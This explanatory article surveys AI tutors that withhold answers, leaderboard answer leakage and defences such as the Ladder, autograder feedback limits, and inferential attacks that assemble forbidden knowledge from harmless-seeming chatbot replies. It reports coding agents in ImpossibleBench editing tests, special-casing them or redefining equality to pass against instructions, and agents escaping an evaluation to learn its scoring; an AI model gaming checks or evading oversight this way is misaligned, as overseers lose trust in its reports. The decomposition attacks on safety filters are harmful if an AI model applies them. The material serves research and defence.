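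Besides withholding the answers, the hint-giving tutor differed from the plain chatbot in having the solutions. The experiment's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Students who used it might have done badly on the exam because it had misled them, so the comparison doesn't establish that withholding the answers protected the third group.

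Bastani and colleagues tested this explanation problem by problem. If the chatbot's wrong answers had caused the harm, students should have done worst on the exam problems whose practice versions it most often got wrong. For errors of logic, by far the most common kind, they found no clear sign of this. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, and the researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch. That is plausible, but the experiment had no tutor that knew the solutions and stated them freely, so it didn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. The hint-giving tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve exam scores over books and notes.

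Unrestricted access to answers doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more recent trial in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary AI tools without restrictions, and about 70% of these did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, and a week later it was still 0.21 ahead.

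The results may differ because the students wanted different things from the chatbot. Students in the Turkish experiment had a list of problems, each with an answer to copy, while the undergraduates had to understand a topic and most often asked for explanations. Among undergraduates who mainly had the AI write for them, the benefits had faded a week later. This comparison is weak, though, because students chose how to use the AI and probably fewer than 10 were in that group.

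Two other trials in 2026 also found that AI tutors can help. *StudentBench* found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, British students who used an AI tutoring platform for science scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, though 31% of students dropped out before the final test. Neither trial set out to compare a tutor that withholds answers with one that gives them.

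*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes a study comparing students with no tutor, students with a tutor that withholds answers, and students whose instructor can let the tutor explain. All three groups would take a test without AI two weeks later.

### Training a tutor to withhold

Developers can also train a model to hold back, so that it doesn't depend on instructions alone. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this by letting a 7-billion-parameter tutor practice on simulated students and rewarding it after each conversation. The reward was

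$$r = s - \lambda f$$

where $s$ is the share of the student's later attempts at the problem that were right, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the researchers chose. The value of $f$ was 1 if AI judges found that the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful, and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 0.75, a tutor that gave away the solution and brought the student to 80% success would earn 0.05. One that gave only acceptable hints and brought the student to 30% would earn 0.30.

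| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Gain in student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Trained, no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Trained, penalty 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Trained, penalty 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| Trained, penalty 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |
| LearnLM 2.0 (Google's tutoring model) | 0.9% | 4.3 points |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between withholding answers and student success, but part of it comes from how they measured success. The student tried the same problem before and after the conversation, so a tutor could raise the score by stating the answer for the student to copy. The gain of 36.2 points without a penalty may therefore reflect very little learning. More encouragingly, the tutor trained with a penalty of 1.5 leaked far less than the untrained tutor and still helped the student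 more.

The students in that training wanted to learn, or at least didn't try to trick the tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) separates leaks caused by ordinary helpfulness from leaks under pressure, and success against the first kind didn't carry over to the second. When Zhao and colleagues tested a tutor from this project, it gave away the answer in 75% of dialogues with the prepared messages and 83% with the trained student. It did no better than the model it was built from, although it took more turns to give the answer away.

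### When a tutor should tell

LearnLM 2.0 almost never gave away answers, but the simulated students who worked with it improved very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest it may give too little help to students who need more direct guidance. The designers of older tutoring programs put the answer in the last hint because some students need that guidance. A student who doesn't know a method may not discover it however good the questions are, and learns very little from being stuck for an hour.

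Most of the systems described here let the tutor tell students part of the solution. The tutor that Xu and colleagues trained may demonstrate a step as long as it leaves the final answer to the student. It raised simulated students' success rate to 69%, compared with 49% for the same model before training, although these students too were tested on the problem they had just discussed. Muttineni and colleagues' record doesn't count steps that students have already done themselves, so students who make progress can keep getting help.

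How much a tutor should reveal depends on the student. In Muttineni and colleagues' simulations, halving the amount the tutor could reveal cut the success rate of step-by-step attempts to collect an answer from 25% to 14%. It also cut the share of problems that weaker honest students finished from 94% to 86%.

A tutor can't easily tell from a message whether a student is stuck or pretending to be. Kadir's system releases a full worked answer only when a teacher, a student's accessibility plan or the platform's rules allow it for that problem, and nothing the student writes can change that.

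## Do scores and test results leak the hidden answers?

Teachers keep exam answers secret so that a good mark shows understanding rather than memory. AI researchers likewise hide the answers to test sets, the questions they use to measure how well a model does on material it hasn't trained on. The organizer of a contest or benchmark marks each entry against the hidden answers and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. Every score therefore reveals something about those answers. Contestants who keep entering can use earlier scores to raise later ones without getting any better at the task.

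### One answer at a time

If a test has 100 hidden yes/no answers and returns an exact percentage score for each entry, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can work out every answer in 100 entries. Suppose the contestant's first list of 100 guesses scores 52%. The contestant then changes the first guess and enters the list again. If the score rises to 53%, the new guess is right, and if it falls to 51%, the old one was. After doing this for 99 of the answers, the contestant can work out the last one from the total.

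Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions and each submission receives only a total score. Changing one answer raises or lowers the score by one point, so the new score reveals at most one bit about the hidden answers. Changing many answers at once can reveal more, because a score out of 100 has 101 possible values. Counting the possible scores shows that fewer than 16 submissions can't guarantee finding every answer, but it doesn't show that 16 are enough.

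Rounding the score hides most changes to a single answer. If the organizer rounds to the nearest five points, 51% and 52% both appear as 50%. But 53% appears as 55%, so a change that moves the score across a rounding boundary still shows. Rounding also does little against someone who changes many answers at once, because the score can then move too far for rounding to hide.

### Climbing without learning

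*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant can climb a leaderboard without looking at the questions. The contestant submits many lists of random yes/no guesses. With 4,000 hidden answers, a random list usually scores within about a percentage point of 50%. The contestant keeps the lists that scored at least 50%, which average about 50.6%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The lists' errors tend to cancel out in the vote, so their slight lean toward the right answers adds up.

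With $k$ entries and $n$ hidden answers, the final list's advantage over guessing is proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so quadrupling the number of entries doubles the advantage. Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so the method needs hardly any adaptive questioning.

Blum and Hardt tried this on 12,000 made-up answers, 4,000 of which counted toward the leaderboard. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000, but it was right only about half the time on the other 8,000. The contest website Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time. The method works even if scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers. To be sure of interfering with it, an organizer would have to round more coarsely than that, which would also hide many real improvements.

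Honest researchers can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with a training set and a holdout set, which is data kept back for testing. Following a common procedure, the analyst picks the measurements that correlate with the outcome in both sets, combines them into a model and tests it on the same holdout set. All the data were random, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%, but a model built from 500 measurements scored over 63% on the holdout set.

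### A perfect score in a cancer contest

Some scores reveal much more than a percentage does. Many contests ask for the probability of each possible answer and score entries by log-loss:

$$\text{log-loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the contestant gave to the right answer to question $i$. A perfect score is zero. The score rewards contestants for being confident when they are right and cautious when they aren't, but they can also choose probabilities that make the right answers easy to work out from the score. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two questions and three options for each. Each of the nine possible pairs of right answers produces a different score, so a single score identifies both answers.

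Whitehill tested the idea in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. Contestants had to sort 512 test images into three categories and could get up to five scores a day. Whitehill worked in batches of up to six images because the $3^6 = 729$ possible sets of answers for six images gave scores far enough apart to tell apart, while some of the scores for seven images were too close together.

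Whitehill recovered all 512 answers from 98 scores, without training any model on the images. Each score revealed about 8.3 bits on average. The entry's log-loss was zero, which tied it with several others for fourth place out of 848 on the leaderboard. The daily limit would only slow the attack, stretching it to about 20 days.

Kaggle had treated this stage mostly as a way for contestants to check their progress. The final ranking used a larger test set, and Whitehill, who had given equal probabilities for all the new images, fell to 225th. That was still ahead of more than 600 contestants, at least partly because the 512 leaked answers made up a quarter of the final set. Whitehill recommended ranking contestants only on examples that had never counted toward a reported score.

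Hiding from contestants which answers count toward the leaderboard isn't enough to prevent leaks. Blum and Hardt's method doesn't need that information, and Whitehill simulated a version of the log-loss attack that works without it, as long as the same answers count every time.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each entry's score with the contestant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. In the example with 100 answers and a margin of five points, a contestant with 50% on the leaderboard who changes one answer sees 50% again, whether the change was right or wrong.

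An entry that beats the margin still reveals something about the hidden answers, but that can happen only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many entries the contestant makes. Nearly all the other replies repeat the one before.

The leaderboard's error is the gap between the score it shows and the true accuracy of the contestant's best entry, meaning its accuracy on an endless supply of similar questions. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the largest error is very likely to be no more than a constant times

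$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of entries, $k$, appears in this limit only inside a logarithm, so with 4,000 answers, going from 1,000 entries to a million raises the limit by about 13%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase would make the advantage from majority voting grow about 32-fold, unless the score became perfect first. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which leaves some room for improvement.

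The guarantee is weak for contests of a realistic size. For 4,000 answers and 1,000 entries, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 22 percentage points, which would be useless for ranking contestants. The Ladder did far better in the test with random guesses, where its error stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. That test used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin by a statistical test, and Blum and Hardt describe this version as mainly a heuristic.

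The proof assumes that the hidden questions are an independent random sample of the kind of question the contest covers. Running a separate Ladder for each team also assumes that nobody enters under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone used ten accounts, the organizer would need about ten times as many answers. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, which doesn't depend on who made an entry.

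The Ladder would have changed little in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 entries from 200 teams, only a few of the top ten moved, by a place or two. But the contest had shown little sign of inflated scores to begin with. Their explanation is that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their best score are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

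### The reusable holdout

A researcher exploring data often needs an answer about each new idea, including those that don't beat the best so far. Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for this. The researcher can use the training data freely but can access the holdout set only through a program that compares each result on the two sets.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on the training data and 69% on the holdout set. If the threshold is a gap of four points, the program normally returns 70%, which the researcher already knew, so the reply confirms only that the two results are close. If another model scores 75% on the training data but 60% on the holdout set, the program returns roughly 60%, with some random noise added. It stops answering after a set number of replies of this second kind. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the researcher can't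 locate it exactly and use it to test single records.

The noise makes the replies differentially private, so no single holdout record can affect them much. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of questions that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In practice, a researcher whose ideas mostly hold up can ask far more questions than one who keeps fitting noise in the data.

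When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout on the random data, the misleading 63% disappeared. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements were related to the outcome, the analyst could still find a good model. Both simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work at those settings without the full guarantee.

Like the Ladder, the method assumes that the records are an independent random sample. It also requires the answer to each question to be an average over the records, such as a model's accuracy. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, argues that the usual alternative, making researchers fix their whole analysis in advance, is too restrictive for most modern work with data. Hardt considers the Ladder more accurate for contests.

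### Several hidden sets

Most organizers rely on simpler measures. Kaggle limits how often people can submit and usually splits its hidden answers in two, using one part for the live leaderboard and the other for the final ranking. Nobody sees a score on the second part until the contest ends, so scores can't leak its answers while people are still competing.

ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, shows what can happen without such a split. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of colored grids and asks for the grid that completes another pair by the same rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how contestants submitted programs that ran without internet access on 100 private puzzles, which earlier contests had also used. By 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), contestants had received about 10,000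 scores on these puzzles, and the organizers acknowledged the risk that entries had come to fit them. The 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, so the 10,000 figure presumably leaves many scores out.

These scores reveal answers much more slowly than scores on yes/no questions do. An answer can be a grid of up to 900 cells, each with one of ten values, so nobody could find it by changing one guess at a time. The scores still show which methods suit those 100 puzzles, and contestants may then choose methods that would do worse on new ones.

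For ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the puzzles, the organizers use separate sets for the live scores and the final ranking. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) lists what each set is for:

| Set | Puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone can see and practice on them |
| Semi-private | 120 | Live leaderboard |
| Private | 120 | Final contest ranking |

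*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries in the 2025 contest, so a live leaderboard still releases a great many scores. Because the final ranking uses a separate set, those scores can make the semi-private set a less reliable test without affecting the ranking.

Extra sets also help organizers detect overfitting. For a second leaderboard in 2024, which allowed commercial models, Chollet and colleagues compared each system's scores on the public and semi-private sets and treated a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting. One of the seven systems they list scored 62.8% on the public puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. However, testing a commercial model on the semi-private set means sending the puzzles to the company that runs the model, and neither the Ladder nor noisy scores can protect them after that.

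### Automatic graders in programming courses

Many programming courses use software that runs the teacher's tests on students' programs and reports the results. Artemis, a grader described in *An Analysis of Programming Course Evaluations* (2021), hides its tests from students but shows a message for each one that fails. These messages help students find their mistakes, but they can also let a student patch a program to pass each hidden test in turn without understanding the general problem.

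*Experiences with Marmoset* (Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues) describes a grader at the University of Maryland that limits how much students learn from its tests. Students see the results of some tests freely. For a second group, they learn only how many tests failed and the names of the first two that failed, such as "testFullHouse" in a poker project. Each report uses one of three tokens, which comes back after 24 hours. A third group stays secret until after the deadline, like the private part of a Kaggle test set.

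In a survey, 53 of 70 students preferred the rationed reports to getting all their results after the deadline, and 49 said the system had encouraged them to start earlier. The survey can't show whether they learned more. Spacco and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison because they thought denying some students the system would be ethically difficult.

Some introductory courses at Berkeley also limit how many times students can run the grader, and the limit resets after a set time. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) explains that students had started running it after every change to their code. This may help them make more progress, but they may also come to depend on the grader.

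Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried a penalty instead of a limit. In a software engineering course with 42 hidden tests, each pair of students permanently lost half of any drop in their grade between one submission and the next, although the teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. The average number of submissions fell from 9.0 in the previous term to 4.6. About a third of the students who answered a survey said they had tested their own code more.

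Baniassad and colleagues emphasize that the median grade barely changed, from 97% to 96%. But the average fell from 92% to 82%, so some students must have done much worse. One group missed the deadline because it waited too long to submit, and 12 others stopped short of a perfect score rather than risk a penalty. The comparison is also imperfect because the teachers dropped a 12-hour wait between grade reports at the same time. The earlier submission count included times when students were only sharing code with their partners, so the grader may not explain all of the fall in submissions.

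More feedback can encourage more guessing. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), students who received AI feedback in layers made three or more submissions on more tasks than the other group did. Resubmitting this often was associated with lower scores on a later test, which offset the emotional benefits of the feedback. Both groups spent about the same total time, so the students with layered feedback probably spent less on each piece of it. Struggling students may submit more often, so the link doesn't prove that resubmitting reduced their learning.

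### AI agents that aim for the test

AI agents that write code also work from test results, and they can pass a test without doing what the user asked. In August 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that had broken out of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

Shortcuts are usually hard to tell from real solutions because both pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by changing tests to contradict the written task. For example, if the correct result of a function was 2, the altered test required 3. They told the agents to follow the written task and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions.

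GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it, or that changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

The agents could read the tests in the main experiment, so these results show what agents do with answers they can see, not how well they can infer hidden ones. With the tests hidden, the agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks. This is unsurprising, since an agent would have had to guess which wrong result each test required. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests avoided that loss, but they could still use the other shortcuts.

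Letting agents submit up to 10 times and learn which tests had failed had a smaller effect. It raised the models' average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary software tasks, and from 33% to 38% on a set of impossible ones.

Clearer instructions sometimes made a much larger difference. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible tasks under a loose instruction and 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On the harder software tasks, a strict instruction only reduced its pass rate from 66% to 54%. Giving it a way to end the task and ask for a person's help reduced the rate further, to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less.

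## Can permitted answers add up to forbidden knowledge?

Contestants can work out a test's hidden answers from their scores, and someone could learn about a dangerous subject from a chatbot in much the same way. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge and usually check this by judging each reply separately. But a person can combine several replies that would each pass that check.

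Suppose a manager must not reveal whether Ann was promoted. Ann and Bob each had a 50% chance of promotion, and the two decisions were independent. If the manager says only that Ann and Bob got the same decision, Ann's chance is still 50% as far as a listener can tell. The same is true if the manager says only that Bob was promoted. But a listener who hears both remarks knows that Ann was promoted, even though a supervisor who checked each remark separately would have approved both.

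*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual safety tests miss this problem, because a chatbot could resist every attempt to make it break its rules and still supply the pieces of a forbidden answer.

### Forcing an answer or inferring it

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One, the security adversary, tries to force a model to produce a forbidden output, for example with a jailbreak (a message that gets a model to break its rules). The attack either works or fails, and anyone who knows which outputs are forbidden can tell from the reply.

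An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, whether or not the model ever states it. The attack succeeds gradually, as the replies make the attacker more confident of the right answer.

An output filter may find nothing to block in the replies to an inferential adversary. Making the model harder to trick doesn't help much either, because this attacker can ask questions the model is allowed to answer.

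Glukhov and colleagues compare the situation to early attempts to protect personal data by removing names. People could still identify individuals by combining the remaining details with other information, and differential privacy was a response to that failure.

### Scoring a change of belief

To measure how well an inferential adversary does, Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacker's belief in the right answer before and after the replies. If $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the right answer, the leakage is

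$$p_{\text{after}} \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. But the second attacker still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief separates the two cases:

| Belief before | Belief after | Score |
|---|---|---|
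| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.22 |

In the last row, the replies have misled the attacker. The score falls only slightly below zero, which suits a developer who worries about people learning the forbidden answer but not about people believing something false.

This choice can count noise as part of a measured leak, especially if the attacker is a small model whose beliefs shift easily. Suppose an attacker's belief starts at 0.25 and then, for no good reason, rises to 0.5 half the time and falls to zero the other half. The attacker is no better informed on average, but the average score is 0.17.

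### Small models questioning larger ones

Glukhov and colleagues tested their argument on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge, but subject experts didn't consider them explicitly dangerous. The researchers kept 744 questions that at least one of two safety filters flagged, so an attacker who asked one directly would have got no reply.

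Three small models served as attackers and four larger ones as targets. Filters checked both the questions and the replies. In one kind of attack, the attacker asked questions that looked harmless separately and combined the replies. The other was an adapted version of PAIR, an existing automatic jailbreak.

Both kinds of attack extracted information despite the filters. Combining harmless-looking replies extracted more information on average than the jailbreak and set off the filters less often. It also worked against a target model that had gone through "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

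That last result has at least two possible explanations. The target may still have supplied ordinary facts that bear on a hazardous question. Or the small model may have improved partly because it worked through the question in steps, regardless of what the target told it. Comparing beliefs before and after can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also counted how often an attacker that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Switching options at random would sometimes do this too, so the difference between the two attacks' rates is more informative than either rate alone.

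Glukhov and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024, and the models they targeted, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are now outdated. The experiment supports the general argument but does not show how much current chatbots leak.

### Limiting what each reply leaks

If sorting replies into safe and unsafe isn't enough, a developer could limit how much each reply leaks, which Glukhov and colleagues call information censorship. The limit, $\varepsilon$, applies to a reply's average leakage, for any question the attacker might ask and across a set of possible starting beliefs.

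In the simplest case, the attacker wants a single true answer, and each reply depends only on that answer and on noise that the defense adds separately each time. The limits on the replies then add up. With a limit of 0.05 per reply, 40 replies could leak at most 2.0 in total, about as much as a rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.9. To keep the total to at most 0.2, the developer would have to limit each reply to 0.005.

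Replies that are connected in other ways can leak more together than the sum of what each leaks alone. Each remark about Ann and Bob leaks nothing about Ann by itself, but together they raise the believed probability of her promotion from 0.5 to 1, a score of 0.69. Both remarks depend on Bob's result as well as hers, so the general formula adds a term for the connections between replies. A developer could also require the limit to hold for attackers who already know Bob's result, but that would rule out the first remark even for people who know nothing about Bob.

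Because the limit is an average, it allows occasional large leaks. Suppose an attacker initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25. A defense that revealed the whole answer one time in 100 and nothing otherwise would leak 0.014 on average, well within a limit of 0.05.

The size of the leak also affects how long an attack takes. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Their tests covered seven models and several kinds of attack, so the figure is only a rough guide for setting a query budget.

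### Why the limit affects honest users

A pharmacist who asks which two medicines are dangerous together wants the same fact as a poisoner. Any limit on what the poisoner can learn from the reply also affects the pharmacist's answer, unless the system can tell the pharmacist from the poisoner.

Glukhov and colleagues turn this into a ceiling on how much an honest user can learn from a reply. In words, it is

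$$\text{honest gain} \leq \varepsilon + U + G$$

$U$ is the uncertainty, measured as entropy, that someone who knew the forbidden answer would still have about the honest user's question. $G$ is how much the reply increases an attacker's confidence in answers that aren't forbidden. For the pharmacist, $U$ is zero because the two questions are the same. The pharmacist can therefore learn no more than $\varepsilon$ unless the reply makes attackers more confident in an answer that isn't forbidden.

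For someone asking about medieval poetry, $U$ is so large that the ceiling hardly matters. The theory therefore predicts a loss of usefulness mainly for people whose work is close to a dangerous subject. It doesn't estimate how large that loss is in practice, and the ceiling could be well above what a real system achieves.

Glukhov and colleagues analyze randomized response, a defense that sometimes replaces the true reply with a random one. This makes each reply less reliable for everybody. A developer would also struggle to check that any defense meets the limit, because the number of possible combinations of questions grows quickly.

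### What the score leaves out

People can improve their scores on a multiple-choice test without gaining a practical ability. Someone who recognizes the right option in a list might never have thought of it alone, and might not know how to use it.

Much of the knowledge is also public. The experiment compared each small model with itself before it had asked any questions, not with a person who could look things up. The scores therefore partly reflect information that an attacker could have found in a textbook. To measure how much a chatbot adds to the danger, a developer needs to subtract that part.

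A real service doesn't know what its users believed beforehand, either. The first and third rows of the table both end with a belief of 0.9, but the first leak is about 19 times as large. The same reply may teach a student something that a specialist already knows. Requiring the limit to hold for many possible starting beliefs avoids guessing, but makes the limit stricter for everyone.

These objections weaken the numbers more than the argument that replies can add up. They also raise the question of which replies would bring someone closer to causing harm. Facts are often easy to find elsewhere, but help with a failed attempt may be much harder to replace.

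### Recipes and failed loaves

Anyone can find a recipe for bread. But a loaf may fail to rise for a dozen reasons, and an experienced baker who hears what you did can often pick out the right one. The correction depends on your own attempt, so no cookbook contains it.

Suppose a procedure has ten steps, one of them is wrong, and each new attempt takes a week. Someone who changes one step at a time will need 5.5 weeks on average. A reply that identifies the wrong step carries only 3.3 bits of information, but it reduces the average time to one week.

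The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organization SecureBio released in 2025, measures how well AI models can give this kind of help. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that people doing lab work often have to interpret ambiguous results and decide what to do next. They draw on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the VCT to assess an AI model called Beam, says the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

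AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop the 322 questions, and that several leading models did better than most experts at troubleshooting. Models have improved since then. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 58%, compared with an average of 22.1% for experts. Even specialists score low because a question can have several correct options and an answer has to get all of them right. The experts answered only questions matched to their specialties, so they and the models didn't take exactly the same test.

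Troubleshooting and understanding don't always improve together. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the same system card, compares Mythos 5.1 with the best earlier Claude results on a separate set of questions about molecular biology protocols. The troubleshooting score rose from 67% to 70%, while the understanding score fell from 80% to 77%. Changes this small may be due to chance.

These tests show that models are good at answering well-posed questions about failed experiments, but not that a person with such a model would succeed in a laboratory.

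### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. The three core tasks stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. The participants used a type of virus that doesn't cause disease.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some replies. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

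| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row compares four people with five, so it shows no sign that the models helped anyone finish. The difference in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance by the usual standard. The difference in the third row was significant, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

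The models may have helped participants get further through the tasks, even if they didn't finish. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

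The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate does make a very large benefit unlikely.

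### Do corrections matter more than facts?

The trial didn't separate corrections from other help, because participants could ask the models anything. Those with AI grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which either better corrections after a failure or better instructions at the start could explain.

Other results suggest why a model with a high VCT score may not help a beginner much. The test's questions come from experts, who know which details matter and describe them in technical language. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to recognize a bad answer. When the task was to choose pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong materials, and participants with AI requested the right ones about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show a technique that is hard to describe.

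Similarly, Anthropic noticed that Mythos 5.1 tended to give experts and other testers optimistic plans and revise them only when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

Corrections may therefore be most useful to a partly trained person, who can describe what went wrong and judge the advice. This inference draws on two different kinds of study, neither of which tested it. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior experience changed how AI affected participants' performance at growing cells, but nearly all the participants were novices.

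The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on a more recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed, and 14 of 16 said the same in another. These figures are participants' opinions, not a comparison with a group that had no AI. In the biology scenario, graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

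So there are good reasons to treat corrections as a separate hazard, but no direct evidence yet that they matter more than facts.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI's safety policy explicitly counts troubleshooting as help that can be harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company changed its training to match this policy. Earlier models learned to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. For instance, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

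Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. A model can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. The policy asks whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, and troubleshooting is one of the things it considers, along with step-by-step guidance, sensitive data and ideas. During training, each reply earns the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

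where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed reply that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. If a general explanation scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it earns 0.7. A good refusal can also earn a reward, because explaining the decision and offering an alternative count as helpful.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completions with refusal training on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. In a controlled experiment where only the safety training differed, safe-completions improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Safe-completions also made replies more helpful and the remaining failures less severe.

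But the reward depends on one request and one final reply, and the evaluation also graded each reply separately. Glukhov and colleagues criticize this approach. An inferential adversary can collect partial answers, but learns very little from a plain refusal based on the topic. We can't tell from the results whether a patient attacker would learn more from a series of safe completions than from a model that refuses more often.

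*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. It keeps the decision to refuse but steers the model toward explaining itself and offering constructive alternatives.

### Anthropic's restrictions on biology

When Anthropic tests a model for biological and chemical risks, it assesses whether the model can help someone through a long series of steps, rather than judging single replies. The assessment includes troubleshooting. Anthropic considers a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) notable if it reaches the expert average, and Mythos 5.1 scored far above that average.

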